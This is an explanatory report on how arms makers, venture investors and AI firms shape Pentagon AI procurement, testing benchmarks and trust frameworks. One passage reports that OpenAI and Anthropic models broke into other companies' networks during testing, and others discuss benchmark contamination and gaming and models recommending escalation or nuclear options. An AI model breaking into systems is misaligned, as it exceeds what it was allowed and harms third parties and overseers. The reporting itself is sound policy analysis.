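The old arms makers still spend far more on lobbying than the new companies, but the gap is narrowing. In 2025 Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX, formerly Raytheon, spent $10.6 million, both slightly less than in 2020. Palantir's spending roughly doubled over the same period to $4.4 million, and Anduril's roughly tripled to $1.7 million, Toh and Ayoub found.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies with Pentagon business increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for the companies' work in the last fiscal year, and the $7.7 million is little more than 0.1 percent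 of that sum.

American disclosure forms show how much a company spent on lobbying and which bills or subjects its lobbyists worked on. They do not show what wording the lobbyists proposed, so they can rarely be used to trace a clause to a company. Some requests are public, however. Schwarz reports that in June 2023 a group of 13 investors and technology companies, including Palantir and Anduril, wrote to the Secretary of Defense asking the Pentagon to modernise, work more closely with private capital, give technology companies better incentives and set up a fund for technologies that had been demonstrated but not yet bought. None of these requests is explicitly about testing, but Toh and Ayoub argue that the industry's talk of AI as the difference between winning and losing wars has added to pressure for shortcuts in testing as well as buying.

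The companies say they are trying to open a closed market and prevent wars. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, complains that the country's most innovative founders face a system that "locks them out". Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, says responsible investment in defence technology is critical to deterring unnecessary wars. The newcomers also face competitors that built political support long ago by spreading their factories across many congressional districts. Toh and Ayoub suggest that Anduril may be copying them, with factories in Mississippi and Georgia and more planned in Ohio and Rhode Island.

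Lawsuits leave better evidence of influence than lobbying does. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, arguing that the terms for buying a battlefield intelligence system shut it out of the competition. The judge ruled for Palantir because the Army had not properly considered whether a commercial product would meet its needs, as a 1994 law required. Palantir later won an $823 million contract for the system, according to Schwarz. The company told investors in 2020 that the victory was "transforming the procurement of goods and services" across the government. The case shows that Palantir changed how the Army buys by holding it to an existing law, though the ruling did not change how the Army tests what it buys.

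### How venture capital favours speed

Schwarz argues that the newer companies' finances explain much of their impatience. A venture capital fund collects money from investors such as pension funds, buys shares in start-ups and aims to sell them within about ten years. Most of the start-ups disappoint. A fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies and hopes to triple its investors' money needs to get $300 million back. If eight companies fail and a ninth returns only its $10 million, the tenth has to bring in $290 million, 29 times what the fund paid. Funds therefore look for companies that could grow enormously, and need them to show progress before they next raise money, usually within 12 to 18 months.

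The Pentagon used to be a poor customer for such companies because most of its contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalise. Investors therefore tried to change the Pentagon, and Schwarz describes them using lobbyists, lawsuits and stories about future war. In these stories, bureaucracy is the main obstacle, the old arms makers' products are obsolete and China is about to pull ahead. Schwarz counts 604 mentions of China in the National Security Commission's final report.

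As evidence that this worked, Schwarz cites changes in what the Pentagon buys and how. It has made more use of other transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. Its Replicator programme aimed to acquire thousands of small autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. A 2022 Pentagon guidebook recommends building prototypes to "fail fast, fail cheap". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told an Andreessen Horowitz event that winning wars required moving fast and breaking things, but never the law or the Constitution. Schwarz's *Beware the Hype* gives Britain's Ministry of Defence a similar warning about venture capital.

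If Schwarz is right, the pressure on testing comes mostly from timing. A start-up selling the video tool can show investors a signed prototype contract long before anyone has tried the software at night or in dust, and its early backers may even sell their shares at a profit before the first operational test. The promise of future improvement can also make the people who are supposed to judge a product more lenient. Schwarz cites research on Babylon Health, a failed medical AI company, which found that regulators did not stop its roll-out despite severe and publicly known limitations, because they had been persuaded that progress in AI would inevitably improve the system.

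The financial incentives are well documented, and some officials plainly talk like investors. It is harder to show that they got their ideas from investors, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want speed, including the war in Ukraine. Congress first authorised other transaction agreements as a pilot in 1989, and Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money spent through them has gone to traditional arms makers. On 10 September 2001, about two years before Palantir existed, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld declared war on the Pentagon's bureaucracy and called for more use of private expertise.

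## How do AI companies help write the tests for AI models?

Contracts and announcements name the companies that the Pentagon pays to design AI tests, so their role is easier to trace than in an Army manual. The best records concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer a written request, or prompt, with text. The Pentagon was hiring companies for AI testing before these models became common. In 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which CDAO later absorbed, announced agreements worth up to $15 million each with 79 vendors to supply testing.

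### Scale AI's test framework

In February 2024, CDAO gave Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers, a one-year contract to work out how the Pentagon should test large language models. Scale AI said it would write benchmarks suited to military uses, build them into its own testing platform and support CDAO's wider testing strategy. One such use was organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what went well or badly.

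A tester can judge software that tells cats from dogs by counting its mistakes on held-out pictures, as DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating* explains. A language model might answer one question in five ways, all broadly accurate but different in meaning, so somebody first has to decide what a good answer contains. Scale planned to do this in stages:

- People from inside the Pentagon would help write prompts, each with a good response.
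- Reviewers would check every pair in several rounds, until the response matched what a capable person in the military would write.
- Scale would keep these pairs as held-out test sets and run existing models on them.
- The results would go into model cards, short documents on what a model is suited to and how to measure its performance.

Officials hoped to automate much of the process so that each new model would get a quick first assessment. Eventually they wanted a model to alert CDAO when it began to go beyond the subjects testers had tried it on.

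Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of twelve after-action reports on a river crossing, three of which mention lost radio contact. A fluent summary that leaves this out will score badly only if the reviewers decided beforehand that the lost contact was essential. A benchmark contains hundreds of such decisions. Pentagon insiders were to help make them, which is a real safeguard, but Scale designed the process and ran the platform.

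The announcements describe plans, and neither CDAO nor Scale appears to have published the finished framework, the test sets or any model cards. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a later policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the project a pilot and argues that the Pentagon still lacks standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. We know that Scale helped design the Pentagon's tests, but not whether any model had to pass them.

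### What else Scale sells to the Pentagon

Scale was already a supplier when CDAO hired it to design tests. In 2022 JAIC had given it an agreement worth nearly $250 million to provide federal agencies with its technology (Demarest, 2024). Scale did not disclose the price of the testing contract.

Scale AI then won larger deals, including a $99.5 million Army research contract in August 2025 and a five-year, $100 million CDAO agreement the following month (Collins, 2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the CDAO agreement's ceiling to $500 million, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quoted Dan Tadross, head of Scale's public sector business, as saying the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal.

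In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Scale's head of defence, Harris (2026), lists the products the agreement covers. Donovan is a program that searches large collections of documents and helps officers make decisions. The GenAI Platform lets government staff adapt language models, test them and put them into use on classified networks. Scale's Data Engine is used to build image-recognition models. Scale's workers label military imagery for it, and their labels include the reference answers for software that helps recognise targets. Any part of the Pentagon can order these products without holding a new competition, and CDAO, which hired Scale to design its tests, pays part of the bill.

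Scale also worked for companies whose models the Pentagon might test. Its 2024 announcement named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere among the organisations that trusted it. Working for so many developers taught Scale how models fail, which is a good reason to hire it. But Scale could lose business if it published a test on which a large customer's model did badly.

In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a non-voting 49 percent stake in Scale. Meta therefore has no shareholder vote on how Scale runs its tests, though knowing that Meta owns nearly half the company could still influence Scale's managers. The one-year testing contract should have ended around February 2025, before the purchase, so the stake is unlikely to have affected that work. It is more relevant to the benchmarks Scale has published since the purchase.

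When one company labels both the training data and the test data, the test can miss the company's own labelling mistakes. For example, Scale's workers might mistake some covered tractors for military trucks when they label training footage for the tool that finds military vehicles. If colleagues with the same instructions then label the test footage, they may make the same mistake, and the test would count the tool as correct when it repeats the error. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon used Scale for both jobs on one system, but Scale's agreement with the Pentagon covers both.

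Scale and the National Institute of Standards and Technology divided the work more clearly. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It built the test with the institute's AI centre under a research agreement from February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts then selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

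Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models often answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, which surprised Scale's research lead.

Fenkell said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale had made sure that no model had seen the questions before, because models learn to do well on widely available tests. But Scale has the questions, so they stay secret only if the staff who know them don't share them with colleagues who prepare training data for developers. Nothing suggests that Scale has let questions leak, but an agency that relies on such a test would be wise to ask how the company separates the two groups.

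The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends that the Pentagon take the lead, with another $10 million for testing and research, or 2 percent of the ceiling on Scale's agreement. The government would not need a developer's secrets to do much of this work. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) gives the example of an agency buying small drones to search disaster sites. A language model in each drone turns text messages into flight commands. The agency knows nothing about the model or its training data, but it can still write its own messages and try out the drones before placing a large order. Because the wording of a prompt changes how a model behaves, the agency needs people who know how to write good test messages.

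### What four AI laboratories agreed to do

Scale mostly sells services to companies that build large models. In July 2025 the Pentagon made prototype agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four companies that build such models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public learned little about the terms until a news organisation sued for the documents and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes their contents.

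The companies agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon, for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. All four also promised feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting advanced AI, and briefings on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. Their engineers and policy experts were to join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis step by step. Google was to lead several seminars on using AI responsibly and to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI methods.

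In return, the companies could receive information about the Pentagon's plans, missions and threats. The list of what officials might share included "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". Officials have good reason to share such data, because a developer that sees a hundred examples of how an intelligence officer wants a report summarised can build a more useful model.

Officials might later score a model on the same examples it was trained on, which would make its score misleadingly high. The clause allowed the companies to receive datasets, but it does not prove that they received any or trained a model on them. The Intercept does not report which datasets, if any, the Pentagon sent, whether it kept others back or which it used for scoring. An outsider would need to know all of this to judge the risk.

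The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of what might go wrong with future models. According to the contracts, the companies can help the Pentagon avoid surprises because they can see the next wave of models coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this reasoning dubious. According to Khlaaf, the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in trusting companies to report the risks of their own products and wants independent assessments instead.

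Khlaaf also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, and asked whether such firms were fit to help build safeguards. The break-ins show poor control, but the public knows about them because the companies disclosed them, and the Pentagon wants this kind of information from its suppliers.

Khlaaf's criticism of the forecasts is harder to answer. A forecast influences what testers look for. If a laboratory's list has many entries about models escaping human control but none about misread map coordinates, a busy test office may spend its time on the first risk and neglect the second. The contract passages that The Intercept quotes do not let the companies make the final decision on risk, so Khlaaf goes further than the evidence in saying that laboratories are taking over life-or-death decisions about risk. But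 an office with few specialists may have no other list to compare with the companies' list.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment to The Intercept. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company's tools support legitimate national security work and refuse uses that cross its published limits. He said OpenAI's agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. His statement does not address Khlaaf's objection, which concerns who assesses the risks. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, but it quotes the contracts directly on most points.

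In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests as rarely as possible. A low refusal rate is also an evaluation norm, because it makes obedience one measure of a good model. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026 lets the company place engineers with military commands to help staff use its system. Those engineers might be the first to notice a fault. The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept is still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks, which could include one. The government also hid the descriptions of items it later added to the contracts,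 citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Some of those items could concern testing.

### The missing benchmark for "model objectivity"

The Pentagon has also ordered benchmarks that nobody outside it seems to have seen. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days (by 9 April) and to make them a primary criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reproduces the passage, in which Hegseth objected to models with "ideological 'tuning'" that stops them from giving objectively truthful answers.

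GAO still described objectivity as a primary criterion in October 2026, but CDAO does not appear to have published a benchmark, though it may have written one for internal use. Without a published text or a named drafter, outsiders can't tell whether a company helped write one.

The nearest public equivalent is a set of contract templates. On 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, sent them to officials who buy AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). They put into practice a 2025 order by President Trump that language models federal agencies buy must be truthful, admit uncertainty and stay politically neutral. The templates include standard wording that tells vendors which documents to supply to show that they comply. Officials then judge whether the information is sufficient.

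The government therefore makes the decision, but the vendor supplies most of the evidence. A benchmark would show how the model answers, whereas the vendor's documents give only its own description of the model and its design. Tenaglia's guidance also recognises that a company reselling someone else's model may have less information to offer than the developer. The government would then be relying on a vendor that hasn't seen the evidence either.

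Objectivity is also hard to define. A tester can look up whether a model gave the right range for a known missile. But a critic quoted by R Street asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal comment on the strategy, objects that the Pentagon made objectivity a main standard for purchases without defining it. Until somebody defines objectivity, whoever writes the test questions will in effect decide what it means.

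### A foreign-policy test without right answers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI built a benchmark to find out what language models recommend in international crises (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, 2025). Three of the paper's seven authors worked at CSIS and four at Scale. Scale's team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students wrote and reviewed the scenarios.

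CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* has 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers turned these into 66,473 questions by swapping the countries involved, then tested seven models on them. When the choice was between using force and avoiding it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 percent of the time and the smaller of two Llama models about 45 percent. Models also tended to recommend less aggressive action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Developers have since replaced all these models with newer ones.

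Jensen and colleagues say that their questions have no objectively correct answers and measure tendencies rather than accuracy. But scoring the answers still required judgement. When a scenario offered three options, for example, they counted a cyberattack as a middle course, below the use of force. A model that recommended hacking a rival's power grid would be scored as less escalatory than one that recommended a naval blockade. The researchers based this ranking on academic research on cyber conflict, but a government that feared for its own power grid might score the two actions differently.

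The results do not obviously favour Scale's business partners. Meta was already a customer, and its smaller Llama model was among the three most inclined to escalate. The main recommendation does suit Scale. It is to avoid using unmodified models for national security and to put models through specialised tests and further training, both of which Scale sells. The advice may still be right, given how widely the models differed.

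The researchers have not released the full set of questions, because they want to test newer models that have not seen them. This also prevents outsiders from checking all the scenarios for bias. There is no sign that the Pentagon has used the results to accept or reject a model, but *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published by the think tank CSIS, cites them to argue that the American and Chinese leaders should discuss common benchmarks for managing crises.

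CSIS and Scale extended the work to nuclear policy in December 2026, with 151 scenarios and about 380,000 responses from eight models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear option about 23 percent of the time and others 8 percent. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Scale warns that the test cannot show whether such gaps come from bias or real differences between the situations, and that nobody should treat the results as a ranking.

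Models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each question about escalation five times, the models gave five identical answers for only 43 percent of prompts on average. If a model recommends a nuclear strike one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and one who asks five times will still miss it about a third of the time.

Scale therefore recommends repeating each question, changing the order of the options, and checking whether the options leave out an answer the models would otherwise give. This is sensible advice that a developer hoping for an easy test would not welcome. Scale was also selling governments tools for judging AI in the same month that it proposed how they should do it.

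### Standards still being written

The Pentagon may not have common rules for AI testing, safety and data, although Developments Today's *Pentagon Works to Establish Common AI Standards Across Defense Providers* describes such rules, with industry working groups contributing to them. Its byline is "DT Editorial AI", and it credits Defense One for the story. But Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026) is about talks in which the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same expectations, after weeks of argument with Anthropic. No official document seems to mention the working groups, so the Developments Today article is poor evidence that industry helped draft a test standard.

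The Pentagon needs a common way to compare models. In May 2026 Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, said it would never be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). In March, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had asked companies for help with a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. They wanted an evaluation harness, which is software that feeds test questions to a model, records the answers and scores them, and a set of benchmarks to run on it.

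DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that officials asked for a system that could assess any vendor's AI against criteria defined by the government. But they also asked companies to propose methods for getting requirements from users, breaking missions into tasks and developing the scoring criteria. The government would then be approving criteria that a company had largely drafted. Unless the contract ruled it out, a company that also sold models or applications could be drafting the criteria for its own products and its rivals'.

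The request includes some protections. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that vendors must explain how their benchmarks would resist gaming, and must set fair reference scores using open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials could rerun these models themselves to check the reference scores.

Congress has ordered a department-wide framework in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, part of the annual defence act. The Secretary of Defense must use it to assess all major AI systems and must appoint a lead official for each area of use, chosen partly for expertise and the ability to set assessment standards. CDAO will lead on business systems and issue guidance on commercial models for the whole department, including models made by the companies that advise it.

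## Who writes the frameworks that say when military AI can be trusted?

To decide whether to act on a model's next answer, an analyst needs more than a benchmark score. The analyst also needs to know whether the test questions resembled today's task and whether anyone has checked the model since. Trust frameworks are supposed to settle such questions. In the United States, a board that included technology executives drafted the underlying principles, vendors supply much of the evidence, and arms makers are helping to develop a way to score ethical behaviour. In Europe, most of the people who wrote one official paper on the subject are company employees, while Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules.

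### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a feeling users have about a system, and it shows in how willing they are to rely on it. A system's trustworthiness is how much trust it deserves, given how often and how badly it fails. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so that people rely on the system where it works and check it where it doesn't. Poorly calibrated trust can get people killed, because analysts may miss an ambush if they distrust a good tool or approve a strike on a farmer if they trust a bad one.

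Suppose the imaginary video tool draws 1,000 boxes around possible military vehicles, 800 of them in clear weather and 200 in snow. It makes 16 mistakes in clear weather and 84 in snow. Analysts who have heard only praise for the tool accept every box, and all 100 mistakes get through. Analysts who know about the snow problem accept the clear-weather boxes but check the other 200 by eye. If they catch 63 of the 84 mistakes in snow, 37 mistakes get through in total.

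Suppose a trust framework measures how many boxes analysts accept without checking. The uncritical analysts score 100 percent and the careful ones 80 percent, even though the uncritical ones let through nearly three times as many mistakes. A seller might like this measure because heavy use helps to sell licences, and an office with orders to speed up adoption might like it too.

The Pentagon's 2022 pathway aimed for "justified confidence" among operators, which is close to calibrated trust. But it also treated trust partly as a route to faster adoption, which carries some risk. Operators are sometimes right to hesitate, and a programme that treats hesitancy mainly as an obstacle may train it out of them.

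### The Pentagon's AI principles

The pathway rests on five principles from the Defense Innovation Board, which Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter had set up to bring in Silicon Valley's ideas. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the board for ethical principles on AI. Eric Schmidt, its chairman, gave the task to the science and technology subcommittee. Subcommittee members wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the project, according to the board's *AI Principles*.

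Several board members had ties to companies that sold to the Pentagon. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019) reported that in 2017 three members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies, a major defence contractor. That year Roma Laster, the official responsible for the board's compliance with ethics rules, worried that members' freedom to visit bases and question officials could expose the Pentagon to accusations of giving vendors an unfair advantage. According to a grievance Laster later filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to the Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon removed her from the board's work that November and denied the grievance.

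The Pentagon told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt's travel privileges were no greater than before. One supporter of Silicon Valley called the affair a textbook case of bureaucrats using rules to slow progress. Just over a year after Schmidt watched drone operators at an Air Force base, Google won a $17 million subcontract on Maven. A person close to the board said Schmidt had not known of Google's involvement. Senator Elizabeth Warren also complained in a letter about Schmidt's undisclosed investments (Senator Warren's office, 2022).

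These complaints concern access, investments and contracts, and the dispute with Laster came before work on the principles began. The complaints give outsiders reason to doubt the board's independence, but they don't show that anyone changed a principle to suit a company.

The board also consulted widely, holding closed sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford with people from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It took public comments at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel the hearing at Harvard. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then scrutinised a draft. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association was one of the outside experts. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) described 15 months of private deliberation and public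 meetings.

Twelve members of the Defense Innovation Board were present for the vote on 31 October 2019, some by telephone. They included Milo Medin of Google and Kurt DelBene of Microsoft, but also academics such as the roboticist Daniela Rus. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a debate about the "off switch question", followed by a unanimous vote in favour, and mention no recusals.

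The recommendations were not binding, as Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* notes. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020, but with different wording. Because both texts are public, readers can compare what the advisers proposed with what the government decided:

- The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text leaves out "outcomes".
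- The board asked for steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The Pentagon promised steps to minimise unintended bias.
- The board wanted either humans or automatic controls to be able to shut down a system that behaved in unintended ways. The Pentagon kept the ability to shut it down but dropped the words about who or what would do so.

The adopted text's omission of the word "outcomes" may matter most. If officers follow every procedure and the video tool still leads them to bomb a school bus, the board's text makes people responsible for the result. Under the adopted text, the officers could answer that they had used the tool with appropriate judgement and care. No public evidence links the change to a company. The government narrowed a principle proposed by a board with several company-linked members.

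Another principle requires military AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses throughout the system's life. This could be awkward for some of those companies today, because a general-purpose chatbot can't meet the requirement as easily as a video tool can. Hardly any companies were selling chatbots to armies in 2019.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, chaired the National Security Commission on AI's group on ethics and responsible AI, according to the commission's *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The group's other three commissioners did not come from the large technology companies.

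Neither the company links nor the broad consultation produced a usable test. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the five principles are not enough to guide development, purchasing and operations, and that the Pentagon first needs standard definitions of its terms. For example, an officer can agree that the video tool must be reliable without knowing whether 90 percent accuracy is enough.

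### The worksheets that vendors fill in

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tried to turn the principles into steps that a project team could follow. From March 2020 it spent 15 months consulting experts in industry, government and universities, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit publishes ethical AI guidelines* (2021). Jared Dunnmon, the unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that many of the companies it worked with had already thought a good deal about the same issues.

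The unit also tested its approach on real projects. Google was a technology partner in one of the two case studies, which covered health care, according to *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”*, a page by the AI company Quantifind. The unit published the guidelines in November 2021 as worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Their questions include how a vendor measures performance, what harm an error could do and how the team will prevent anyone from manipulating the model.

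Eleven vendors piloted the worksheets the following year. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that in some cases the vendor's first answers were too short to show whether the project complied. One vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercially sensitive details of its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted a description of the vendor's measures, not its source code.

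Toh and Ayoub summarise the same review more harshly, writing that contractors tend to leave out sensitive information or even basic details about how their algorithms work. The review describes short first answers and one vendor with a specific worry about secrecy. But the unit's technical and ethics specialists could recognise a poor answer and ask again. The unit called their expertise integral to the guidelines' success, and an office without such people might have accepted the worksheets without questioning them.

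The unit estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three, and longer for risky projects. It also found that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and suggested that buyers reward this when comparing bids. That seems reasonable as long as buyers check the work as well as the paperwork, since otherwise they may reward good writing instead.

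After delivery, the government knew much less. The Pentagon often lacked the people and tools to monitor vendors' performance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Its customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. Most vendors that had reached deployment were slow or hesitant to share their plans for running and maintaining their models unless they had to. If a new camera made the video tool less accurate, the tool's maker might be the first to know and could decide when to tell the Army.

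The guidelines are not law, though a contract can require a company to follow them. When a contract does, the unit's acceptance of the completed worksheets usually means it is satisfied. The unit counted the process as a success if a team disclosed and recorded problems, even if the team did not solve them. A vendor could write that its tool fails in snow and still complete the process. This encourages candour, which a strict pass mark might discourage, but somebody else then has to decide whether the tool is acceptable.

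The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub say it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

### Arms makers and the measurement of ethics

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, wants to measure ethical behaviour directly. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV. Three went to Lockheed Martin, the research centre of RTX, and the American arm of the Swedish arms maker Saab. The other four went to three smaller technology companies and the University of New South Wales. Saab is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of New South Wales with Arizona State University, as ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework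 for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports.

The contractors are building software that generates many versions of a military scenario, from ethically easy to ethically hard. An easy version might show a tank alone in a desert. A harder one might place an ambulance beside the tank, and a still harder one might hide both in smoke. The benchmark would rate each version's difficulty and measure how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA hopes this will give developmental and operational testers a common language. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the idea to technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that engineers still use to describe how mature an invention is.

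Engineers at Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab know what confuses a sensor. But the companies could later sell weapons that testers judge on this scale, which gives them a stake in which scenarios count as hard. The contractors are not setting a pass mark, and DARPA has some protection against this conflict of interest because it hired seven teams with different approaches, appointed advisers on ethics and law, and intends to make the resulting tools public.

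DARPA, not its contractors, made one of the most important choices. It defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and it treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. A critic might object that a weapon can faithfully carry out an intent that is wrong, but that is an objection to DARPA's choice. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, has said of its prospects, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

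Even with a perfect scale, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are taking over that decision because governments have not agreed on limits. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

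The American frameworks support part of this argument. The principles and the worksheets contain no such limit, so someone has to supply one for each system, and the vendor is well placed to suggest it. But Starr had worked on commercial nuclear power, so even in Khlaaf and West's model case an industry insider proposed a number, which public bodies could then accept or reject.

### Who drafts the frameworks elsewhere?

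European companies take part more openly. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) names 16 authors. Ten work for companies, including Airbus, Thales, Indra and the missile maker MBDA. Three work for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two for universities and one for the agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence. The EU's defence ministries approved the paper, which offers "food for thought" and has no legal force. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

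Much of the advice would not help companies sell their products. The authors ask for "product-neutral evaluations", which are based on military standards and do not favour any one company's product. They warn against relying on humans as the only safeguard when technology fails, and question whether faster decisions are always better. They also want a way to approve updates in small steps, so that a force could change a model overnight for the next day's mission. Makers would welcome quicker approval, but it would also help a squadron whose enemy had just changed tactics.

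A passage on deception is more questionable. Enemies will always find new tricks, such as painting tanks pink, but the paper calls this a remote concern while AI still struggles with basic tasks such as driving across country without satellite navigation. Elsewhere, it describes attacks on models as a significant threat. Experts whose work CNAS summarises want tests to include deliberate attacks on data and models, and want special care taken with systems meant for use where an enemy will try to deceive them. A company whose video tool fails to recognise pink tanks would prefer the more relaxed view. But the author list does not show who wrote the passage, so there is no basis for blaming a company for it.

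France, NATO, Britain and Australia divide the work differently, as do the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM):

| Framework | Who drafted it | Who decided | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Agency white paper (2025) | Company, ministry and university experts | EU defence ministries approved it | No |
| Confiance.ai methods (France, 2021–2024) | Companies and research institutes | The consortium | Only if a buyer or regulator requires them |
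| NATO certification standard (begun 2023) | A board of national representatives | Allied governments | Only where NATO or its members apply it |
| JSP 936 (Britain, 2024) | The Ministry of Defence | The Ministry of Defence | Yes for the ministry; for companies, through contracts |
| *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Australia, 2021) | Defence and research-centre authors, after a workshop | It was a technical report, not official policy | No |
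| REAIM declarations (2023, 2024 and 2026) | Governments | Each country chooses whether to endorse | No |

Industry had its largest role in France. Confiance.ai was a four-year programme with a budget of about €45 million. Its founders, including Airbus, Thales, Safran and the warship builder Naval Group, developed methods and tools for showing that AI in critical products can be trusted. The carmaker Renault and the industrial gas company Air Liquide were also founders, and they had little reason to accept a method that suited only arms makers. Their involvement gave some protection against bias, though it would not help with purely military problems such as decoys. Airbus and Thales employees later helped write the European Defence Agency's paper.

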